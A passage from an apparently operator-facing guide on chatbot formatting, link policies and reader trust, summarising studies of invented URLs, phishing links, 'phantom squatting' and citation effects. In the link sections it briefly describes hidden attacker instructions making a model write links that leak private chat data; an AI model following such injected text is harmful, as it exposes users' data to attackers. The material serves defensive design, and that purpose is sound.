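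Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang report in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that, after the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell below most of the leading models in the 2024 rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a far larger effect than the three Markdown features. An operator who finds a model's answers bloated should therefore probably address length before banning bullets.

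Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on past votes rather than an experiment. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer longer and better, so the correction may remove credit that the answer deserved. An experiment could show voters the same answer with and without its formatting, which would separate the effect of formatting from the quality of the content.

Style control has since become one of several corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time. On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting a new kind of vote collected in the middle of ordinary chats. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its formula.

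These corrections change the ranking but not the votes. A developer that trains a chatbot on the raw votes will still reward bold type and lists, so operators can't count on a high-ranked model to format sparingly. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of AI agents based partly on what happens during real tasks, such as how often users download the files an agent makes. Bold type should have less influence on such measures than on a vote between two answers.

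### Choosing a format for each channel

The wordings in this table are untested starting points for four common channels:

| Channel | What works | A rule to start from |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Paragraphs, with lists, tables and code blocks where they help | "Write in paragraphs. Use a numbered list for steps and a table to compare several options. Put code in a code block. If the user asks for plain text, use no formatting." |
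| Text message | Short sentences and typed numbers | "Replies go out as text messages, which show Markdown marks as typed. Write plain sentences. Start each step on a new line with its number." |
| Speech | Sentences that make sense when heard once | "Software reads your answers aloud. Use no symbols or layout. Give one step at a time and wait until the user is ready for the next." |
| Document | Headings, full paragraphs and tables of figures | "Write in full paragraphs under headings that describe each part. Use tables for figures and lists only for separate items." |

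The operator of a chat app should check that every version displays Markdown properly. A table that fits on a laptop screen may be too wide for a phone, in which case two or three sentences are easier to read.

A text message can present a list in order without formatting, but it can't reproduce the columns of a table. To compare three phone contracts by text, a bot can name the one that suits the user, explain why, and offer details of the other two. This also works in speech, where a table's figures would be hard to remember. A voice assistant also has to convey the structure of its answer in words. It can say "There are three steps" so that the listener knows when the instructions will end, and use words such as "first" and "after that" in place of numbers. Program code and long reference numbers are hard to take down by ear, so the assistant should send them by text or email if it can.

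In a document, headings help readers find the part they need, and people who use screen readers can jump from one heading to the next. This works only if the software turns Markdown into real headings. If the user pastes the text into a word processor that doesn't convert it, the hash marks will stay in the text. For a long or difficult report, the experiments suggest it is better to ask for the content first and the layout in a second request.

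Some bots serve several channels at once. The operator can name the current channel in the system prompt so that the model writes differently for a phone call and a web page. Writing one answer and converting it with code is cheaper, and code can easily strip the bold type from a paragraph. But if it strips the layout from a table of contract prices, the listener hears the prices without knowing which contract each one belongs to. If it strips the marks from a list, it can't supply missing connecting words such as "because".

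## Links: forbid them, restrict them or check them

Unlike bold type, a link adds a claim to the answer, namely that a page exists at this address and supports the answer. That claim may be false. An operator can ban links, limit the model to addresses from a known source, or check each address before the user sees it.

### Why models invent addresses

Web addresses follow patterns that make them easy to guess. A shop might keep its refund policy at `/returns`, `/help/refunds` or `/support/returns-policy`. A model trained on thousands of these addresses can write a convincing one for a shop whose policy it has never had access to.

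A link needs the exact address. If the page is at `/returns`, a request for `/return` will usually produce an error. A slightly wrong name does little harm in prose, since readers understand "refunds page" even if the shop calls it "Returns".

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorted 809,455 non-existent addresses from two small 2025 models by the part that was wrong:

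| Wrong part | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Page | 49.7% | Named a missing page on a real site |
| Subdomain | 39.5% | Put an invented prefix, such as "billing", before a real site's name |
| Domain | 10.8% | Made up the whole site |

The team designed its prompts to provoke mistakes, so the table shows what kinds of address these models invent, not how often they do it. About nine in ten of the invented addresses were on real sites. A customer who lands on a shop's error page can start again from the home page. An invented domain is more dangerous because anyone can buy it.

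### How often links fail

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from chatbots that can search the web. They used two sets of questions, DRBench and ExpertQA. Other researchers had already collected answers from 23 systems to DRBench's 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, and Rao and colleagues analysed ten of those systems, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also put ExpertQA's 2,177 questions, from specialists in 32 fields, to three newer models and collected 168,021 links.

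Their software requested each address and counted it as non-resolving if the server returned an error or couldn't be reached. They made an exception for the error that publishers' sites often send to automated visitors, because those pages nearly always exist. The software then looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and the link was stale. Otherwise, the team classified the link as hallucinated.

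These are the results for the ten DRBench systems:

| System | Links | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with search | 2,376 | 7.8–8.5% | 3.0–3.2% | 4.8–5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with search | 4,042 | 5.4–5.9% | 4.6–4.8% | 0.8–1.1% |
| Four OpenAI models with search | 1,421 | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% | 0% |
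| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Across the ten systems, 3–13% of links were hallucinated and 5–18% did not resolve. The paper gives a DRBench total of 53,090 links, but the counts for these ten add up to 23,269, so the larger figure presumably includes systems the team left out.

The eight models that search and then answer had a combined hallucination rate of 4.8%. If errors are independent, an answer with ten links at that rate has a 39% chance of containing at least one invented address. The two deep research agents, which search and read over many rounds before writing a long report, had a combined rate of 10.7%. Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of their links, averaging 113 per report, about 15 of them hallucinated by this measure. OpenAI's had a lower rate than the search models' average, so the combined rate is stronger evidence against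 Google's agent than against deep research in general.

Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may combine parts of web addresses from the pages it reads, while OpenAI's may cite only pages it has visited. They couldn't inspect either system to check.

The four OpenAI search models had no stale links. Any large set of real search results should include a few pages that have since disappeared, so the team concluded that these models made up every address that failed. That is plausible, but the method may have contributed to the result. If a system adds a tracking code to its links, searching the archive for the exact address can miss a saved copy of the page.

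Failure rates also varied by subject. In ExpertQA, 5.4% of links about business and 11.4% of links about theology did not resolve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a failure rate of 17.4% in medicine and 4.0% in mathematics. The medical rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 7.1% and 5.3%. Health bodies often revise and move their pages, which may explain some of the failures in medicine.

The ExpertQA links came from the lists of pages that the search tools returned, not from the text of the answers. The dead-link rate therefore covers the pages a model could choose from, and the share a user sees may be higher or lower. GPT-5.1's rate also depends heavily on how its Reddit links, 18% of the total, are counted. Reddit blocks rapid automated checks, so the team tried some of these links by hand, found that they worked and counted them all as live. Counting them all as dead would have raised the model's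 overall dead-link rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

### Does a missing archive copy prove invention?

The Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page. If a local newspaper deletes an article before the archive saves it, an accurate link to the article will look like a hallucination. Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds, but they also acknowledge that gaps in the archive raise the rates. Other errors lower the rates, such as when a website redirects every unknown address to its home page, which makes an invented link appear to work.

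A later study suggests that the gaps matter. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations that 613 users of four chatbots had donated. They applied a similar archive test to the links in the answers, and they could also see which of those links the search tool had returned:

| Chatbot | Links cited | Working | Classified as hallucinated | Of these, returned by the search tool |
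|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 168,510 | 86% | 3,277 (1.9%) | 3,190 |
| Claude | 5,668 | 88% | 68 (1.2%) | 60 |
| Grok | 1,950 | 92% | 5 (0.3%) | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 7,610 | 88% | 132 (1.7%) | 132 |

Most of the remaining links were impossible to classify, often because a site blocked the check.

About 97% of the "hallucinated" links came from the search tool. The model didn't invent those addresses, so most were probably real pages that vanished without an archived copy. Only 95 of the 183,738 links (about one in 1,900) both failed the test and came from somewhere other than the search results, although the users' data exports may not include every address that a model wrote in its text.

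The two studies differ in other ways too. Amani and colleagues counted a page as missing only if the server reported that it didn't exist, whereas Rao and colleagues also counted timeouts and server faults. The donated conversations were everyday ones and include newer models. Still, operators should treat the claim that up to 13% of links are invented as a high estimate. The estimate of how many links don't work is more reliable.

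A dead link is equally useless to a user whether the page has moved or never existed. The operator needs to know which, because a fresher search index will fix stale links but won't stop a model from making up addresses.

### Login pages and fraud

A working link can do more harm than a dead one. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, wording the questions as an ordinary user who had lost a bookmark might. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the models' answers included 97 domains, 33 of which (34%) didn't belong to the right brand. Twenty-eight of those were unregistered or had no active content, and the other five belonged to unrelated businesses.

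Netcraft counted each domain once, no matter how often the models named it, so its figures don't support its conclusion that a chatbot could send more than one in three users to the wrong site. If a model gave the right site 90 times and ten different wrong sites once each, 10 of the 11 domains would be wrong, but only 10% of the answers would be.

The 2025 test used models that weren't browsing the web. In June 2026 Netcraft put similar questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which search before answering. According to its report *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, 1.7% of the 2,905 responses contained a malicious link, and 0.28% of the 20,706 links were malicious. These percentages can't be compared with the earlier 34%, which included harmless and inactive sites. The malicious links led to real sites run by criminals, rather than to domains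 the model had guessed, as in 2025. In one case, the first link in a Copilot answer led to a copy of the Wells Fargo login page.

Shopping questions seem to be riskier still. The company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands and found risky shops in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to buy and only 9% warned against it.

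Criminals can also profit from invented addresses by registering them, which Unit 42 calls "phantom squatting". On 8 March 2026 its two test models produced addresses on a non-existent domain that resembled a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March someone registered the domain and put up a fake shop to collect card details. In another case, an attacker registered a domain 51 days after the models produced it and used it to distribute a malicious Android app. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) adds that different models often invent the same domains, which makes them easier to predict.

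None of this proves that the attackers got the names from a chatbot. In another case, a criminal had registered a fake address for a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. Adding "business" to a bank's name is an obvious trick that both people and models can come up with. The origin of the name makes no difference to a customer who follows the link. Unit 42's estimate that about 250,000 invented domains are still for sale is hard to reconcile with its breakdown, in which only about 88,000 addresses had an unregistered domain. Both Unit 42's parent company and Netcraft sell protection against these attacks.

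Links can also carry private data from a chat to an attacker's site, as in the attack Grok was vulnerable to. An AI agent that opens links by itself may send the data without anyone clicking.

### What a ban removes and what it leaves

Suppose a tenant in England asks how soon a landlord must return a deposit. The correct answer is within 10 days of the two agreeing on the amount. A model without search wrongly says 28 days and adds an invented gov.uk address. A ban on links removes the address but not the mistake:

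| Answer | What the tenant can do |
|---|---|
| "Within 28 days", with an invented link | Click, get an error and perhaps become suspicious |
| "Within 28 days." | Search for the rule without any lead |
| "Within 28 days, under the Deposit Return Regulations." | Search for regulations that don't exist |
| "Within 10 days of agreeing the amount", with a link to a real page that says so | Confirm the answer in a few seconds |

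The second answer is safer in one respect, because it can't lead anyone to a criminal's site. But without a link, the tenant can't find out that the link is dead, which would show that something is wrong. A dead link doesn't show that the claim is false, since a model can attach a bad address to a correct statement.

The third answer invents a title instead of an address. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's academic citations and 18% of GPT-4's referred to works that didn't exist. The fake citations paired real journal names with made-up articles, and 18% of them included a link, compared with 5% of the real ones. Those models are old and worked from memory, but the study shows that leaving out links doesn't prevent false sources.

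None of these studies compared the same chatbot with and without a ban on links, so the suspicion that a ban makes models invent more titles is reasonable but untested. A ban could also have the opposite effect, because a model that takes "no links" to mean that the user doesn't want sources may stop naming any.

A ban on links does the most harm when the chatbot has searched the web, because the model then has real pages to cite. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, Grok's search tool returned about 41 web addresses per answer that used search, but those answers cited an average of 0.7, so users learned almost nothing about where the information came from. Links help readers check an answer, and they also affect how much readers trust it.

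Asking the model in the system prompt not to write links is also a weak defence against data theft. An attacker's hidden instructions may cause the model to write a link despite the rule, so the operator needs code that deletes unapproved addresses and an app that won't load images from them. An agent's tools for opening addresses need separate limits.

### Claude Code's conditional rule

A less strict rule allows links only under certain conditions. In *Claude Code System Prompt*, a third-party copy of the prompt Anthropic's coding agent was using on 9 December 2025, Claude must "NEVER generate or guess URLs" unless it is confident that they are for helping the user with programming. It may use URLs from the user's messages or files.

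The second part is sound because the model doesn't have to guess an address that the user supplied, although the address may still be out of date or malicious.

The exception for programming is harder to defend as a safeguard. Read literally, it requires Claude to be confident about what the link is for, but not that the page exists. Claude could guess the address of a software manual and still obey the rule. Anthropic presumably accepts the risk because programmers need many links to documentation, and models were trained on a lot of it. An agent that can open pages can also find out if a link is dead.

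Unit 42 argues that invented addresses are particularly dangerous in programming. A developer may paste one into a program, which then sends data to it automatically for months. The program fails until someone registers the domain, and from then on the new owner receives the data.

An operator who wants to copy the rule could base it on a link's origin instead of its purpose, for example "Give a link only if the user supplied it or you opened the page in this conversation." Code can verify that condition, but it can't verify whether a model was "confident."

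The same prompt includes the address of a page for reporting faults and an instruction for Claude to look up its own documentation when users ask how the product works. These cover the questions where Anthropic could foresee a need for links, so Claude has to guess less often.

### Using only links from retrieved pages

Yelp, the business review site, gave a detailed account in 2026 of how it restricts links in its customer support chatbot. The model works from about 370 support articles, many of which contain links. The company had expected it to copy these, but found that it frequently made up others. The system now handles a general question in these steps:

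1. A model decides what kind of request the message is. Requests about cancellations and reviews get a fixed reply because they carry legal or financial risks.
2. For a general question, software compares the message with the titles, summaries and headings of the articles.
3. It retrieves up to five articles that are similar enough to the question.
4. The model receives the full articles and an instruction to answer only from them.
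5. Code checks the answer for safety, length and valid links. Every link has to come from one of the retrieved articles.

The allowlist is therefore different for each question, which makes it stricter than a single company-wide list. The answer to a billing question can't include a link from an article about photos, even if the link works, unless the search also retrieved that article.

Yelp hasn't published figures on how many bad links the check catches, or said what happens to an answer that fails. Its new chatbot resolved twice as many requests as the old one, but the old one relied on menus and fixed phrases, so that result has little to do with links. Yelp also reports that its search finds the right articles about 94% of the time. In the other cases, an answer can pass the check with a real link to the wrong article.

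The check should compare the whole address, not just the site name. About half of the invented addresses in Unit 42's data pointed to missing pages on real sites, and a list of approved sites would let those through. Checking the whole address also protects private data better, because an attacker who can't change any part of an address can't add text from the conversation to it.

An operator can go further and never let the model write a web address. The software numbers the retrieved pages, the model writes "source 2", and code turns that into a link. The model can still pick the wrong number, but it can't misspell or invent an address. Discourse's template for links to forum posts works in a similar way.

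A rule that restricts links also has to cover searches that fail. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, asked four models to list exactly 50 domains owned by each of 36 brands. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 74% right from memory but 4.7% with a search tool. The tool had timed out for most of the brands, and the model invented plausible domains instead. When the search worked, as it did for Google, the model got 78% right.

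The demand for exactly 50 domains encouraged guessing, as fixed numbers tend to do. But the model did far better with the same demand when it answered from memory. A failed tool call may have left it with an unfinished task and no instruction for what to do next. An operator can supply one: "If the search fails or finds nothing useful, say so and give no link."

Even a real link that looks relevant may not support the sentence before it. Amani and colleagues broke chatbot answers into claims and used a model to compare these with the pages that the answers cited or the search returned. The citation directly after a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time. Other pages cited in the answer supported some of the remaining claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims had support only in pages that the search had returned but the answer hadn't cited. At least 15–20% had no support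 in any of the pages.

Those unsupported claims were also the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 for factuality on a five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. The model that judged support agreed with people about 93% of the time, but that figure comes from only 30 examples. An allowlist can't check whether a page supports a claim, so a second model or a person has to do it.

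### Checking each link before the user sees it

A live check requests the address and looks at the response. Rao and colleagues built a tool for this called urlhealth, which consists of 83 lines of Python. It puts each address into one of four groups:

| Result | What the tool found |
|---|---|
| Live | The page loads |
| Dead | The page is missing, but the archive has a copy |
| Likely hallucinated | The page is missing and the archive has no copy |
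| Unknown | Any other response, such as a block or a timeout |

They gave the tool to three models and had them answer 435 ExpertQA questions, checking and replacing their own links as they went. The share of non-resolving links in the final answers fell sharply:

| Model | Before | After | Average rounds of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 |
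| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 |

The "after" figures leave out the unknown group, which made up between 10% and 20% of the addresses. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 such links in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share applies here, about 2% of GPT-5.1's links were dead links that the tool did not detect. That is more than the 0.6% it detected, but still much better than 16%.

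Some of the improvement may also come from citing fewer pages. In the main ExpertQA test, GPT-5.1 had 46 links per question, because the count included everything its search returned. With the tool, it had 11. The paper doesn't make clear whether the "before" figure also covers the full search results. If it does, the experiment compared a long list of candidates with a short list of citations.

In an early trial with GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still bad. It ran the checks but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, in one case over 14 rounds. An operator using a small model shouldn't let it decide which links to keep. Code can check the links, delete any that fail and return the answer without another round.

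A live check has two further weaknesses. It shows only that a page loads, so a fake bank site passes, and an invented domain that fails the check in March may pass in April because a criminal has bought it. The check also contacts the site, and so sends it any private data in the address. The software should therefore first compare each address with an allowlist and test only those that match.

Asking the model whether a site is genuine isn't a reliable check. When Mashood and Nabeel asked models whether a brand owned a given domain, their answers mostly reflected caution. Without tools, the models wrongly rejected 74–92% of the domains the brand did own. A tool that looked up who had registered the domain reduced this to 20–33%. This lookup can help a security team decide which sites to investigate, but an operator that knows its own addresses doesn't need it.

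### Choosing a rule

The choice depends mainly on where the chatbot could get a correct address:

| Situation | Links to allow | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| No search | A short list that the operator maintains | Code deletes all others |
| Search of the operator's own pages | Links in the pages retrieved for this question | Code compares the whole address |
| Search of the open web | Pages the model opened for this answer | Code compares the address, then checks that the page loads |
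| Signing in, paying or downloading an app | The operator's list only, even if the chatbot can search | Code deletes all others |

A support bot without search may need only 20 or so links, such as a refund form and a contact page. The operator can give each link a short name, let the model write the name, and have code replace it with the address. This keeps long addresses out of the prompt, and the operator changes only one entry when a page moves. Someone still has to maintain the list. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of the web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible, so a weekly automatic check for broken links is worth the small effort.

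If a user asks about something outside this bot's list, the bot can suggest a search phrase, such as "gov.uk tenancy deposit return". Unlike an address, a search phrase still works when a word is slightly wrong. For a bank's login page, the bot should instead direct people to the bank's app or the address printed on their card, because fraudulent sites also appear in search results.

A chatbot that searches the open web should normally give links, since it has real pages to show and its users have no other quick way to check what it found. A rule for one might read:

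> Link only to pages that you opened for this answer. If the search fails or finds nothing useful, say so and give no link. Put each link next to the claim it supports. Don't name a report, law or organisation as your source unless it appears on a page you opened. For signing in or paying, use only the links on the list below.

This wording is untested. The sentence about reports and laws is meant to keep the model from inventing titles instead of links. But it would also stop the model from citing a law it learned about in training, such as one governing tenancy deposits, whenever the search missed that law. An operator whose users mostly ask about well-known laws could let the model name them from memory, as long as it labels them as unchecked.

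## How length, formatting and links affect what readers believe

A style rule can change how much readers trust an answer without changing whether the answer is correct. Extra trust is useful only if the answer is correct, so operators need to know whether a rule makes readers more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones.

Readers' confidence is calibrated if, of the answers they consider 80% likely to be right, 80% are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. Suppose three people rate the same ten answers, six of which are right:

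| Reader | Confidence in the answers | Average confidence | Chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% for all ten | 90% | 50% |
| Ben | 60% for all ten | 60% | 50% |
| Cara | 80% for five (four are right) and 40% for five (two are right) | 60% | 71% |

The last column is the AUC, the measure used earlier for AI judges, with ties counting as half. Ana is overconfident by 30 points. Ben is calibrated, but his ratings don't help him decide which answers to act on. Cara is calibrated and can partly tell correct answers from wrong ones. A rule that makes every answer look less reliable could correct Ana's overconfidence, which would leave her in Ben's position. For Ben to judge answers as well as Cara does, the chatbot has to give him some sign of which ones are doubtful.

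### Longer explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions, each with an AI model's answer and explanation. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

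People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.6. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers separated the two better, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained clues about likely errors that the explanations left out.

A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a statement of about nine words such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Short explanations made people more confident than the bare statement did, and long explanations made them more confident still. The extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the evidence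 favoured no real difference.

This is good evidence that length alone can give readers unwarranted confidence. The measured amount of overconfidence is harder to apply to current chatbots, because the models are old and the researchers deliberately included many questions the models found difficult. The models got only 50–63% right, so anyone who expected a chatbot to be right most of the time would have looked overconfident.

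In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Some answers were right and some wrong, and each came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Explanations made people more likely to adopt Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong.

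The one exception was that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so this finding rests on few examples. But it suggests a drawback of very short answers, which give a careful reader no reasoning to check for errors.

A small 2026 experiment points the same way. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge 15 AI answers to reasoning questions. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and seven were wrong because the researchers had changed the conclusion and left the reasoning intact:

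| Length of the wrong answer | Estimated chance that a reader spotted the error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% |

The intervals overlap, and each length averaged just over two wrong answers, so the medium-length wrong answers may have contained more obvious errors. The experiment is too small to support any particular word count.

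Length may also affect how well people understand an answer. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding. For example, a 50% chance would become about 44%. Students with harder problems may have received longer replies, so length may not be the cause. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even after the analysis controlled for length, which is a reason to choose carefully what to cut.

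### When persuasion is useful

Detailed answers can also correct mistaken beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate how likely a claim was to be true, read an AI response and rate the claim again. Participants also rated their agreement with opinions before and after reading a response. Sparse responses had one fact and one citation, while detailed ones had at least two facts, two citations and two statistics.

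Detailed responses moved people further towards the AI's position. In the factual half of the experiment, the AI was always right, and the share of correct judgements rose from 63.3% to 80.0% with all versions of the responses combined. Cutting the detail from accurate answers could therefore leave more people with false beliefs. Length, citations and statistics all increased together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no link between the length of an AI's answers and how persuasive they were, but the average lengths it compared differed by only about 21 words.

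Whether explanations do more good than harm depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose that adding an explanation raises the share of answers people accept from 70% to 80%, regardless of whether the answers are right. For every 1,000 answers, the effect would be:

| Chatbot's accuracy | Extra right answers accepted | Extra wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 5 |
| 55% | 55 | 45 |

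If a chatbot is 55% accurate, close to GPT-3.5's accuracy in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, a rule that removes explanations stops users from following almost as much bad advice as good advice. At 95% accuracy, it stops them from following 19 times as much good advice as bad, which is worthwhile only if mistakes are very harmful. An operator could still make short answers the default and have the chatbot explain when the user asks.

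### Do links earn the trust they create?

Links also raise trust, sometimes even when they are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some people were shown relevant web pages as citations, and others were shown random pages from other participants' questions.

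Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so one citation produced most of the increase. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the increase appears small. After they adjusted for age, education and other traits, relevant citations added about 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13.

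When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from trust in answers with no citations. Checking was generally associated with lower trust, but this may be because people are more likely to check answers they already doubt. Discovering a random citation didn't noticeably lower trust in the chatbot's later answers.

A much larger experiment found that adding links to Google's AI summaries raised trust, and that broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, representative of US adults, summaries answering nine questions on subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. However, the effect of links on trust was significant for only three of the nine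 questions, which did not include the one about vaccines.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied preference instead of belief. They collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two answers from chatbots that search the web. Using a method like Arena's style control, they estimated how strongly each feature went with winning:

| Feature | Association with winning |
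|---|---|
| Longer answer, all questions | 0.334 |
| Longer answer, factual lookups only | 0.156 |
| More citations | 0.209 |
| More claims whose citation supports them | 0.29 |
| More claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.27 |

Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. This doesn't prove they believed the claims, since someone can prefer an answer because it lists sources to read and still doubt it. The votes also came from ordinary use, so something else about the winning answers may explain part of the pattern. The weaker preference for length on factual lookups suggests that operators can shorten those answers with less risk of annoying users.

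The experiment by Kim and colleagues is the main evidence in favour of links, and the only one of these experiments to test them on answers known to be right or wrong. Clickable sources made people rely less on the chatbot's wrong answers and more on its right ones. Explanations increased reliance on right answers more than sources did, but also increased reliance on wrong ones.

These results may be compatible. Kim and colleagues asked people to find the correct answer and used realistic sources that an AI service had supplied, so people could settle the question by opening a link. Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted a summary, and a broken link gave them nothing to check it against. Links seem to help readers who have a reason to check and a relevant page to read, while other readers may treat them as a sign of quality.

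### How often readers open links

Most readers don't open the links. The Decoder reports that Pew Research Center followed 900 US adults through nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link inside it 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one.

The summary may not account for all of that difference. Li and Aral found that Google showed AI results for 49% of searches phrased as questions but only 4% of searches for a particular site, where people nearly always intend to click.

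Chatbot users check references somewhat more often, at least in experiments. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that people checked most with ChatGPT, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people hovered over a citation, which revealed its address, for 9.8% of the answers that had citations.

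He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested four source layouts on 394 people. People hovered over sources much more when they were more visible, but rarely clicked on them in any layout. Only a sidebar of sources next to the text made people agree more with the answer, so this layout could persuade readers without leading many of them to check the sources.

If 1,000 people read a wrong answer with a link to a page that contradicts it, ten will open the page at a click rate of 1%, and 120 will at 12%. The other 880 to 990 see that there is a source, which may reassure them. Because most readers won't check the links, the operator has to make sure they work and support the claims.

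Although few readers click links, one who does can report an error, and the operator can then correct it for everyone. This is much harder when the answer has no source. More people check occasionally than the rate per answer suggests. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one over ten questions.

Showing the evidence next to each claim saves readers a click, but it may not change how much they rely on an AI's answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that took AI answers about research papers and matched their claims with evidence. The interface lowered people's stated trust in the AI but had no significant effect on how much they relied on the answers. With 26 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

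### Which readers benefit from short, plain answers?

Short answers are most useful for people who can't judge an explanation and would otherwise take its length as a sign of quality. Being less confident in a chatbot's answer may lead them to ask a professional, but it won't give them the right answer. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, when participants rejected a model's multiple-choice answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

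Readers who know the subject or have time to check lose more under a rule that removes reasons and sources. A nurse may notice that an explanation confuses two drugs, but could not spot that mistake from a bare "yes". A short answer with one verified link would suit these readers better than a bare answer or a long one.

The case against formatting is much weaker, because none of these experiments measured whether bold type, headings or lists make readers more confident. The votes described earlier show only that people tend to prefer formatted answers. Banning Markdown might reduce unwarranted confidence, but operators have no good evidence that it does.

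### Stating doubt in a few words

A short answer can express uncertainty. The shortest statements Steyvers and colleagues tested were about nine words long and expressed three levels of certainty: "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". Across all lengths of explanation, people's confidence rose with each level.

At first, the researchers used the three phrases regardless of how likely the model was to be right. They then simulated an honest chatbot by keeping only the ratings in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability, with "not sure" for low probabilities and "sure" for high ones. In those ratings, people's confidence followed accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own multiple-choice answers didn't improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

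Adding the same warning to every answer would give readers no such help, and it can make them doubt correct answers. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, neutral responses moved people's ratings an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. People also moved away from the AI's position more often after a hedged response (22.7% of cases) than after a neutral one (17.6%). The AI was always right in the factual half, so people who moved away from its position there became less accurate.

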